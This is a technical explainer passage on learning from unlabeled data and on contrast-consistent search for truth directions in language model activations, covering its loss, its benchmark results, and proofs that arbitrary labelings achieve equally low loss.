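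The result is consistent with Rigollet's because it concerns the worst case over all thresholds, including those that cut through a cluster, which the cluster assumption rules out. Even under that assumption, Ben-David and colleagues argue, a learner using only labeled data in d dimensions needs at most about d times as many labels as one that also uses unlabeled data. Activations have many dimensions, so unlabeled data could still greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

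They conjectured that some constant limits the gain for every type of classifier. Mey and Loog report that a slightly weaker version holds for classifiers of limited flexibility, but that the conjecture is false for infinitely flexible ones. The weaker version has a factor that depends on the classifiers' VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that equals d + 1 for linear classifiers in d dimensions. In *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) found a family of problems in which the factor does grow with the VC dimension. According to Mey and Loog, the paper also showed that if every possible labeling of a finite set is allowed, so that one point's label gives no information about another's, knowing the distribution brings essentially no advantage.

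### A boundary in the wrong place

Low-density separation is the preference for class boundaries that pass where data are sparse. Mey and Loog knew of no work that had formalized this preference directly and proved guarantees for it, although it seems to follow from the cluster assumption, since a boundary between two dense regions has to cross a sparser one. Ben-David and colleagues give three examples in which it fails even though each class has a single density peak and there are no distractors.

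In the first, the two classes are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centered at 0 and the other at 2. The best threshold is at 1, where it misclassifies 16% of the points. The data are also densest there, so no low-density valley separates the classes. A search for low density would move the threshold out to one of the tails, where nearly every point gets the same label and the error approaches 50%. In the film-review example with round clouds, the data have exactly this shape along the sentiment direction.

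The second example does have a valley in its density, but not at the best threshold. One Gaussian is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold is at about 1.66, while the bottom of the valley is at about 2.36, because the wider class extends further toward the narrower one. Ben-David and colleagues add the error rates of the two classes and report a total of about 0.17 for the best threshold and 0.21 for the one at the bottom of the valley. If both classes are equally common, the best threshold misclassifies 8.5% of all points and the other misclassifies 10.8%.

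The third case is an extreme one, in which placing the threshold at the density minimum doubles the error. Suppose that between 0 and 1 the density of the first class falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, in arbitrary units, while that of the second rises from 0 with a slope of 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. The two lines cross near 0.5, which is the best threshold, and the misclassified area there is about 0.25. The total density is 1 − εx, which falls very slightly until the first class ends at x = 1. The minimum is therefore at 1, where the threshold misclassifies all of the second class's area to its left, about 0.5. If the second slope were slightly steeper than the first, the minimum would be at 0, the other end of the overlap.

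The last two failures are mild compared with finding the wrong split. A classifier with 10.8% error instead of 8.5% still tracks the right property, and a modest number of labels would be enough to adjust its threshold. The first example is more worrying for a label-free probe, because a search for sparse regions cannot detect the category even though it is real and has a good linear classifier.

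### Compatibility

Balcan and Blum proposed a framework that covers all these assumptions. The user specifies a compatibility function χ(h, x), which scores from 0 to 1 how well a classifier h fits an unlabeled point x. The average score over the data is the compatibility of h, and 1 minus that average is its "unlabeled error rate", which can be estimated without labels.

For low-density separation, χ can increase with the distance between x and the boundary. In co-training, each item has two separate descriptions, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links pointing to it, and χ is 1 if the classifiers for the two descriptions agree and 0 otherwise. Entropy also fits the framework if χ = 1 − H(p)/0.693, which is 0 for a completely uncertain prediction and 1 for a completely certain one. All four probes in the original film-review table then have a compatibility of 0.92.

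In this framework, unlabeled data help by eliminating incompatible classifiers, which leaves fewer to distinguish using labels. This works only if the target is highly compatible and most of the alternatives are not. If the data form a uniform ball, for example, every boundary through the center is equally compatible, so the unlabeled points eliminate none of them. In the best case, the remaining candidates are few and far apart. Balcan and Blum proved that co-training with linear classifiers can then succeed with a single labeled example, if the two descriptions of an item are independent once its class is known.

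Ben-David and colleagues object that the approach gives the user no way to verify the first condition. The user can measure the compatibility of any proposed classifier from unlabeled data, but cannot check that the target classifier is compatible without knowing which classifier it is.

Labels collected later may not correct a wrong guess. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if the user keeps only classifiers above some compatibility level, and all of them differ from the target on more than a fraction ε of the data, then the error stays above ε however many labels are added. In the film-review example with a weight of 1 on each direction, the capitals probe has a compatibility of 0.72 and the sentiment probe 0.16. A user who required at least 0.5 would discard the sentiment probe and could not recover it even by labeling all 1,000 reviews.

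Balcan and Blum's framework partly addresses the problem of a mistaken preference. The learner can minimize the labeled error plus a penalty for incompatibility, instead of using a fixed cutoff, so that enough labels outweigh the preference. Labels helped Grandvalet and Bengio's method overcome misleading clusters in much the same way.

### With no labels at all

Every positive result so far uses at least one label. The theorems establish how quickly labels can be assigned to groups found in the unlabeled data, assuming that those groups are the relevant ones. There are 2^K ways to give each of K clusters one of two labels, and all of them satisfy the cluster assumption perfectly, so the assumption gives no basis for choosing among them.

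In the original film-review example, with the reviews at exactly four points, there are 2^4 = 16 possible labelings. Two of them give every review the same label. The other 14 form seven splits, because swapping the two labels leaves a split unchanged. Three of the seven divide the reviews evenly: by sentiment, by capitals, and by a combination that groups favorable reviews in capitals with unfavorable ones in ordinary type. A linear probe cannot produce the combination, because no straight line separates two opposite corners of a rectangle from the other two. It can produce the sentiment and capitals splits equally well.

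The number of labelings grows quickly as the data become more varied. Five independent yes-or-no properties that each clearly separate the activations would produce 32 clusters and about 4.3 billion labelings. Only ten of these correspond to one of the five properties or its reverse. Limiting the search to simple boundaries removes most of the rest, but provides no basis for choosing among the five properties.

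Treating the most prominent grouping as the interesting one requires an extra assumption about the target. That assumption may hold for a particular dataset, but Seeger argues that no structure in data is interesting a priori. What an unsupervised method finds depends on which features describe the examples and how one measures the distance between them. For a probe, the network and the choice of layer determine both. The influence of these choices fades only with enough labels.

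Very few labels can be enough to identify the right probe. Suppose a search on the film reviews has left four candidates: the sentiment probe, the capitals probe and the reverse of each. All four remain without labels, but one correct label eliminates the reversed sentiment probe. The capitals probe and its reverse each match a randomly chosen label half the time, so the chance that either matches all of ten labels is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

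## How does contrast-consistent search look for truth, and how well did it do?

A few labels are enough to pick out the right probe from a handful of candidates, but Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for questions on which nobody has reliable labels. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that answering a yes-or-no question once with "yes" and once with "no" produces two statements, exactly one of which is true. CCS doesn't require anyone to know which one.

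### Building and centering the pairs

The researchers write out each question twice, with a different answer each time. For the review "I loved this movie", the question is whether the sentiment is positive or negative. One text ends with the answer "positive", and the other is identical except that it ends with "negative". The two texts form a contrast pair. Any two answers will do, as long as exactly one is right.

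The language model processes the two texts separately, and the researchers record the activations at the last token, usually in the last layer. This gives two vectors for each question, φ⁺ and φ⁻. The two texts differ in their final word and in whether the statement is true. To remove the effect of the final word, the researchers subtract the average of all the φ⁺ vectors from each φ⁺, and the average of all the φ⁻ vectors from each φ⁻. They also rescale the vectors, which matters less.

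The film reviews show why the subtraction is necessary. Suppose the activations of the 2,000 texts vary along three directions:

- the answer word, at +5 for "positive" and −5 for "negative"
- the truth of the statement, at +1 for true and −1 for false
- the typeface, at +3 for capitals and −3 for ordinary type

A probe that used only the answer word could assign 0.99 to every text ending in "positive" and 0.01 to every text ending in "negative". Its predictions would be confident and opposite within each pair, but it would classify all 1,000 reviews as favorable. Subtracting the averages moves every text to 0 on the answer-word direction but doesn't change the other two directions, because their averages are already 0.

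The subtraction has much the same effect as the balance term. It makes the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ average to zero, so a linear probe can't confidently give the same answer to every question. But if one answer is usually right, the subtraction also removes some of the information about truth. With 90% favorable reviews, the texts ending in "positive" average +0.8 on the truth direction and the others −0.8. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between the two members of a favorable pair from 2 to 0.4. If every review were favorable, the gap would disappear.

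Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets, so their results don't show how much balance matters. Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. CCS did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected from the arithmetic. When trained only on incorrect solutions, it did about as well as on balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising and the arithmetic doesn't explain.

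### The two losses

The probe is the usual linear one, with weights θ and a constant b. It assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first member of the pair and p⁻ for the second. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of the sum of two losses:

Consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

Confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. Here are both losses for some typical predictions.

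| Prediction for the pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided about both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite and confident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The same, reversed | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A useless probe can minimize either loss alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss. Only confident, opposite predictions bring the sum of the two losses close to zero. A probe that ignores the activations does best by always outputting 0.4, which gives a total loss of 0.20.

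For a consistent pair, the confidence loss behaves much like entropy. CCS also links the two members of a pair, which entropy minimization does not do. For the film reviews, the capitals probe and a probe that follows truth had tied under entropy minimization, but their CCS losses are very different. Both members of a pair have the same typeface, so the capitals probe assigns 0.99 to both or 0.01 to both. Its average loss is 1.45, compared with 0.0001 for the probe that follows truth.

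This protection covers only properties that affect both members of a pair in the same way. A network may also represent combinations of a property and the answer word. Farquhar and colleagues proved that CCS can find features other than truth.

Training starts from random weights and can end in different places, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that the answer is "yes":

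p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

and predicted "yes" if the result was above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which happens exactly when

θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0

The constant b cancels, so the prediction depends only on the displacement from one member of the pair to the other. The true and false statements therefore don't have to lie on opposite sides of a boundary. For example, scores of 5 and 3 give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, which would label both statements true, but the prediction is still correct if the first statement is the true one.

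### Which group is "true"?

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so Burns and colleagues had to report whichever naming of the groups gave the better accuracy on each test set. This choice raises the average accuracy of coin flips on 400 test questions only from 50% to about 52%, but it can raise the accuracy of a probe that has found something real from 20% to 80%.

They also described a way to tell without labels which group is true and which is false. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that the combined statement falls into is the false one. This works only if the language model can handle such combinations and the groups correspond to truth. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

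Researchers still often use labels for this step. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated statements in model output, includes CCS and uses training labels to decide whether to flip CCS's scores. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random true example above a random false one.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, logical entailment, story endings and common-sense questions. They took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with the two answers equally common, and worded each task in several ways. They mainly compared contrast-consistent search with calibrated zero-shot prediction, in which they asked the model for an answer directly, then shifted the threshold so that it gave each answer half the time. A probe trained with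 labels served as an approximate upper limit.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS scored 77.6% on T0's activations, well below the 90.5% the model reached when asked directly.

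CCS's average gain of four percentage points without labels was notable at the time, though it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. Most of the gain came from T5; the other four models gained only 1.9 points on average. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording than zero-shot prediction, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

The probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This would be hard to explain if CCS had learned only a quirk of each dataset. Another test used a version of DeBERTa whose outputs contained little information about the answer, because the answer word came in the middle of the text. CCS reached 93.7% on product reviews, while predictions based on the outputs reached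 71.6%.

In the test closest to the original motivation, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most of the models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seemed to still contain the right answers when its output did not.

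Two details in the paper weaken that interpretation. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the effect may have come more from the unfamiliar format than from the false content. The CCS result also used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, the misleading prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as sharp a drop as for zero-shot prediction. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable setup.

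### The pairs do much of the work

CCS combines a new kind of data with a new loss, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Burns and colleagues helped separate the two by keeping the contrast pairs and replacing the loss with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻, it averaged 70.1% accuracy, about 98% of CCS's. A different clustering method applied to the same differences averaged 70.2%.

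The film reviews show how the pairs could have this effect. In the centered activations, the variance is 9 along the typeface direction and 1 along the truth direction, so the first principal component would be the typeface direction. Both members of a pair share a typeface, so taking the difference between them cancels it and leaves +2 or −2 along the truth direction. The variances are now 0 and 4, which makes truth the most prominent property even though the network hasn't changed.

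Almost any probe would succeed here. The displacements lie entirely along the truth direction, so the sign of θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) depends only on which statement is true, unless θ is exactly perpendicular to that direction. A randomly chosen θ would classify every review correctly once someone had said which group was which. In real activations, other differences between the two texts interfere, so random probes do worse, but they are still a more informative baseline than coin flips.

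Fry and colleagues included random probes in their comparison, which covered five datasets and three models. They also proposed a loss of their own,

L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

where σ_d² is the average squared difference between the two scores in a pair, σ_m² is the average squared sum of the two scores, and θ has a fixed length. Minimizing it favors scores that are far apart and centered on zero, and λ determines the trade-off. The right-hand column of the table gives the cosine similarity between each method's weights and those of CCS, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

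| Method | Average accuracy | Similarity to CCS weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 64% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 71% | 0.78 (between repeated runs) |
| First principal component of the differences | 73% | 0.17 |
| New loss, with λ chosen for accuracy | 76% | 0.38 |
| Probe trained with labels | 87% | 0.36 |

CCS beat random weights by only seven points on average. With DeBERTa, it scored 95.5% on film reviews, against 80.7% for random weights. But on news topics it scored 50%, while random weights averaged 65% and the first principal component reached 82.5%. The new loss's 76% can't be fairly compared with CCS, because the researchers used labels to choose λ. They concluded that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, not the specific loss.

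The similarities show that probes with quite different weights can be about equally accurate. They may still detect the same property, because many boundaries can separate two groups that are far apart in a space with a thousand dimensions. Two probes that are each right on 92% of the questions must agree on at least 84%, so they give mostly the same answers whatever their weights. At 70% accuracy, they might agree on only 40% and could be following largely different properties. Fry and colleagues compared the probes' weights but left comparing their predictions for future work.

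Fry and colleagues also found that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the CCS outputs for UnifiedQA's decoder clustered around 0.5, yet 97.8% of the answers were correct. UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, which probably helped. The encoder's outputs were much more confident but only 52.3% accurate. Fry and colleagues therefore advise against treating CCS outputs as probabilities. The finding also casts doubt on comparing losses between parts of a network, which is how Burns and colleagues chose between encoder and decoder.

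### What the loss contributes

It would be too simple to conclude that confidence and consistency are irrelevant because principal component analysis does nearly as well. In a follow-up project that began in 2023, EleutherAI, a research group, showed that principal component analysis on contrast pairs rewards both. If A and B are the scores of the two members of a pair, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

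The two variances are large when the scores lie far from their average, which resembles confidence. The covariance term rewards scores that move in opposite directions, which resembles consistency.

EleutherAI then varied the weight of each part. It used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". It trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard ones with "Bob". The variance terms helped, while the consistency term reduced average performance across all layers. But the differences were small. The best combinations reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the equal mix that corresponds to principal component analysis. EleutherAI considered the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

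In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately, using activations from Llama-2-7B. On five datasets where the full method worked well, its average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%. The averages ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss.

This drop could be expected, since the confidence loss stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The consistency loss alone still did poorly, at 58% to 74%, when the researchers blocked that solution directly by fixing the length of the weights and removing directions in which the data do not vary at all. Their explanation is that the consistency loss favors directions along which the activations vary very little. Both scores are then near zero, so they add up to nearly zero whether or not the direction has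 anything to do with truth. The confidence loss steers the probe toward directions of high variance, where the scores are less likely to cancel just because both are small.

However, the direction of highest variance does not always separate true from false answers. When Schouten and Bloem used activations from the answer word, the first principal component of the differences matched CCS on most datasets. When they used activations from the period after it, the component's accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets, while CCS stayed above 90%. The information was still present in later components, with the second working well on two of these datasets and the fourth on the other.

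For example, suppose an unrelated property has a standard deviation of 10 and its values in the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a variance of 100 + 100 − 180 = 20, enough to outrank truth, whose differences have a variance of 4, even though the two members mostly agree on the unrelated property and are exact opposites on truth. Schouten and Bloem argue that a search should therefore measure contrast relative to the overall variance along a direction. Their two methods for doing this matched CCS closely wherever CCS was reliable, and they don't depend on random starting weights as CCS does. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 sets of starting weights.

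Even a perfect measure of contrast would need pairs that differ only in truth. COPA, one of the datasets in the 2022 study, asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, the choices are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. Often one choice is also more pleasant than the other. Schouten and Bloem found that the most contrasting direction in Llama-2-7B appeared to separate good outcomes from bad ones. It predicted the correct choice only 53% of the time, while the second most contrasting direction did so 70% of the time.

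## If any split can score equally well, which one does a probe learn?

In many COPA questions, the two members of a pair differ in pleasantness as well as truth, so a probe can be confident and consistent about either property. This problem extends beyond COPA. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any way of answering a set of questions yes or no, some probe gives exactly those answers and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

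### Every labeling ties

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be the correct answer, the typeface of the text or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe whose outputs for the two members of a pair are

p⁺ = h, p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is then

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both equal h, so the probe answers exactly as the rule does. The proof assumes only that h's values are 0 and 1.

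A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but this makes little difference. The table compares five probes on four questions: whether a cat is a mammal, whether Rome is in Spain, whether gold is a metal and whether a shark is a bird. It gives p⁺, the probability each probe assigns to "yes" being the right answer. In each case p⁻ is 1 − p⁺.

| Rule | Cat | Rome | Gold | Shark | Average CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
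| Correct answer | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Correct answer, reversed | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| Question is about an animal | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| Coin tosses | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Always yes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |

Four questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings, and all 16 have the same loss. For every question, the consistency loss is zero and the confidence loss is 0.02², whichever answer the probe scores higher. CCS only compares the two answers to the same question, so reversing the answer about Rome doesn't change the total loss.

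Flipping the prediction for any single text also leaves its entropy unchanged, because H(p) = H(1 − p). With 1,000 questions, and so 2,000 texts, about 10^602 sets of confident predictions have the same average entropy. CCS ties together the predictions for the two texts in each pair, which reduces the number to about 10^301.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem extends the tie to imperfect probes. It uses a version of exclusive-or, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two things is true, that also works for probabilities:

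a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

This equals a when b is 0, and 1 − a when b is 1. Take any trained probe p, write f for the yes-or-no answers it gives, and let g be any other set of answers. The exclusive-or f ⊕ g is 1 wherever the two disagree. The transformed probe is

p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g)

The new probe p′ keeps the original probabilities where f and g agree, and subtracts both of a pair's probabilities from 1 where f and g disagree. It therefore always gives the same answer as g. Suppose the original probe gives 0.7 and 0.1 for a pair on which f and g disagree, which means "yes". The new probe gives 0.3 and 0.9, which means "no". The probabilities add up to 0.8 for the original probe and 1.2 for the new one, so the consistency loss is 0.04 both times.

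The original confidence loss does change, from 0.01 to 0.09, because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the loss with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both pairs then have a confidence loss of 0.01. With this correction, for any trained probe that answers correctly and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss, so a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth.

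### The same result for images

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one about disentangled representations, which describe data by separate factors. A disentangled description of a photograph might use one number for the object's shape, another for its color and a third for its position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can find such factors from unlabeled data without further assumptions.

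The Gaussian case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent, with the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. Any images generated from z₁ and z₂ could equally have come from u₁ and u₂, with a suitably adjusted process for turning factors into images. But changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so a description that separates one pair of factors mixes the other. Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent continuous factors, Gaussian or not, have infinitely many such alternatives. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinitely many unlabeled examples would not help tell them apart.

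Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets, with six settings for each method and 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights. The seed and settings seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

They think the task may still be possible, since assumptions about the model and the data may favor the right factors. They mention Comon, who showed in 1994 that independent factors are recoverable if they are not Gaussian and the data are a linear mixture of them. Sentiment and typeface in the film reviews meet both conditions. Comon's method could recover them as two separate directions, but it would not identify which one the user wanted.

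Labels resolve the ambiguity only if they include cases on which the candidate splits disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes fitted in contexts where the truth could be inferred from the answer prescribed to a model. The probes could not distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, and testing them on more data of the same kind did not reveal the problem. After the researchers added labeled examples from contexts where the truth could not be inferred this way, a probe recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model.

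### What a linear probe can express

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the unwanted probes exist, but their theorems don't show whether such probes can be linear or whether training would find them.

For the film reviews, a CCS probe that sorts by typeface must give opposite answers for the two members of a pair. Both members have the same typeface, so the probe has to combine the typeface with the answer word. Let c be +1 for capitals and −1 for ordinary type, and let a be +1 if the text ends with "positive" and −1 if it ends with "negative". The probe needs a score proportional to c × a, which is an exclusive-or written with signs. No weighted sum of c and a equals their product, so the network must already have a separate direction for it. Subtracting the averages does not remove that direction, because among the texts ending in "positive" the product is just c, which already averages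 zero.

Truth has the same form. If s is the sentiment of the review, the statement is true when s × a = +1. But for a network trained to predict text, computing whether an answer fits a review is obviously useful, while computing whether a typeface "fits" an answer word has little use.

Networks nevertheless seem to represent many combinations of features with no apparent use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that linear probes could often detect the exclusive-or of unrelated features, such as the presence of the word "true" and the presence of the word "banana". Readers of the post suggested two explanations. The network may represent one feature slightly differently when another is present, and in thousands of dimensions a small but systematic difference is enough for a probe to detect. Or the early layers may compute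 many combinations before it is determined which ones the later layers will need.

Under either explanation, the participants expected these combinations to be much less salient than basic features. If so, a linear probe might be able to sort the reviews by typeface but be unlikely to learn to do so. But Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with random added words suggests that such a combination is sometimes salient enough for a probe to learn it.

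Requiring the probe to be linear may hardly restrict it on the training questions, because a linear probe can fit almost any division of the texts when there are fewer texts than activation dimensions. Schouten and Bloem point out that this is often the case. For example, 1,000 questions give 2,000 texts, while Llama-2-7B activations have 4,096 dimensions.

The main restriction comes from subtracting the averages. This makes the scores of all the texts with the same answer sum to zero, apart from the probe's constant, so a linear probe can't answer "yes" to every question or "no" to every one.

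Any mixture of yes and no is still possible, which leaves 14 of the 16 labelings in the four-question example. Six have two yeses and two noes, so the probe can be equally confident about every question. The other eight need unequal scores. To answer "yes" only about gold, the probe could give the first member of the gold pair a score of +12 and the first members of the other three pairs −4, with opposite scores for the second members. Even a score of −4 gives a probability of 0.018, so the loss is still tiny.

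A probe that fits an arbitrary labeling has memorized the training texts. Its outputs on new questions would tend to be inconsistent, so measuring its loss on held-out questions would expose the problem. The same check would not expose a probe that sorts by typeface or pleasantness, because new questions have those properties too.

### How weight limits favor wide separation

With plain entropy minimization on the original film reviews, a probe can separate the points by either sentiment or typeface. If the weights can grow without limit, there is no best probe, because scaling up the weights brings the entropy of any split arbitrarily close to zero, as long as no point lies exactly on the boundary.

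In practice, something always limits how large the weights grow. A penalty on the weights or a fixed length for them favors the more widely separated split. Without either, training time sets the limit. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, trained their CCS probes for 1,000 passes through the data with no weight penalty.

A short calculation shows why limited training time also favors wide separation. For scores near zero, the entropy is approximately

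H ≈ 0.693 − z²/8

Suppose a property's two groups lie at +m and −m, and the probe gives the property a small weight w. The scores are ±wm, so the slope of the entropy with respect to w is about −wm²/4. Because this slope is proportional to w, gradient descent makes the weight grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to m².

Capitals have m = 3 and sentiment has m = 1, so the ratio of their growth rates is nine to one. By the time the weight on capitals has grown tenfold, the weight on sentiment has grown by a factor of only 10^(1/9), or about 1.29. Soon afterwards most predictions are confident, the slopes shrink, and the weight on sentiment is unlikely to catch up. This ratio applies to plain gradient descent. Farquhar and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and can narrow or widen the gap.

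### Two properties in competition

The film-review example has no noise, so it can't show what happens when groups overlap. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied how linear classifiers adapt to new data that contain an irrelevant feature. They made two simplifications that help here. They held the length of the weight vector at 1, because otherwise the loss could fall just by inflating the weights, and they replaced entropy with

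loss = exp(−|z|)

This is 1 for a point on the boundary and, like entropy, falls exponentially as the score moves away from zero in either direction.

Here is an invented example with that loss. Each activation has two entries:

x₁ = 3s + noise, x₂ = mt + noise

The signs s and t are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Let t be the target variable and s the distractor. A probe of length 1 is just an angle α in the plane, with the score

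z = x₁ cos α + x₂ sin α

At 0° the probe follows s, and at 90° it follows t. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1 at every angle, so only the positions of the groups change. For a group whose scores are centered on μ, the average loss is

g(μ) = √e × [e^(−μ) Φ(μ − 1) + e^μ Φ(−μ − 1)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. At an angle α, half the points belong to groups centered on ±(3 cos α + m sin α) and the other half to groups centered on ±(3 cos α − m sin α). The loss at that angle is the average of the two values of g.

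| Angle | Loss when m = 1 | Loss when m = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (follows s) | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 25° | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| 50° | 0.240 | 0.279 |
| 70° | 0.366 | 0.197 |
| 90° (follows t) | 0.405 | 0.131 |

When m = 1, the loss rises all the way from s to t. A probe that starts exactly at 90° stays there because the slope is zero, but this is a local maximum, so even a tiny change in angle sends the probe down toward s. t is a real category, and a probe at 90° would classify it correctly 84% of the time. Once the probe has moved to s, its accuracy on t is 50%.

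When m = 2.5, the loss peaks at about 50.5° and falls toward both ends. A probe that starts below that angle turns toward s, and one that starts above it turns toward t. If all starting angles are equally likely, 56% of runs end at s and 44% at t. A probe that reaches t classifies it correctly 99.4% of the time and stays there, even though a probe at s would have a lower loss.

The difference comes from the shape of g. Turning the probe slightly away from t moves half the points further from the boundary and the other half closer to it. When the groups overlap at the boundary, the first half gains more than the second half loses, so turning raises the score. When the groups are well clear of the boundary, the losses are larger and turning lowers the score. In this example, the change happens when m is about 1.2. Entropy itself follows the same pattern, with a local maximum at t for m = 1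 and a local minimum there for m = 2.5.

A balance term would not change this, because s and t both divide the data evenly and so give an average prediction of 0.5. The method would also look excellent to a user who wanted s, since with m = 1 it would find s from almost any starting point without labels.

### Principal components and random starts

The approximation H ≈ 0.693 − z²/8 also explains why confidence objectives and principal component analysis often give similar results. While a probe's predictions are still uncertain, lowering entropy means raising the average squared score. For centered data and a probe of fixed length, the average squared score is highest along the direction of greatest variance, which is the first principal component. In the example above, the variance along s is 10, while the variance along t is 2 when m = 1 and 7.25 when m = 2.5, so principal component analysis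 picks s in both cases.

When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on a model's activations on film reviews using only the confidence loss, the probes' weights had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016. Probes trained with only the consistency loss had almost no weight on the leading components.

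Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions instead of the weights. CCS and principal component analysis gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. Since principal component analysis has no explicit consistency requirement, the researchers took this as a sign that the requirement contributes little. One would also expect this agreement if both methods follow the most prominent direction in the data.

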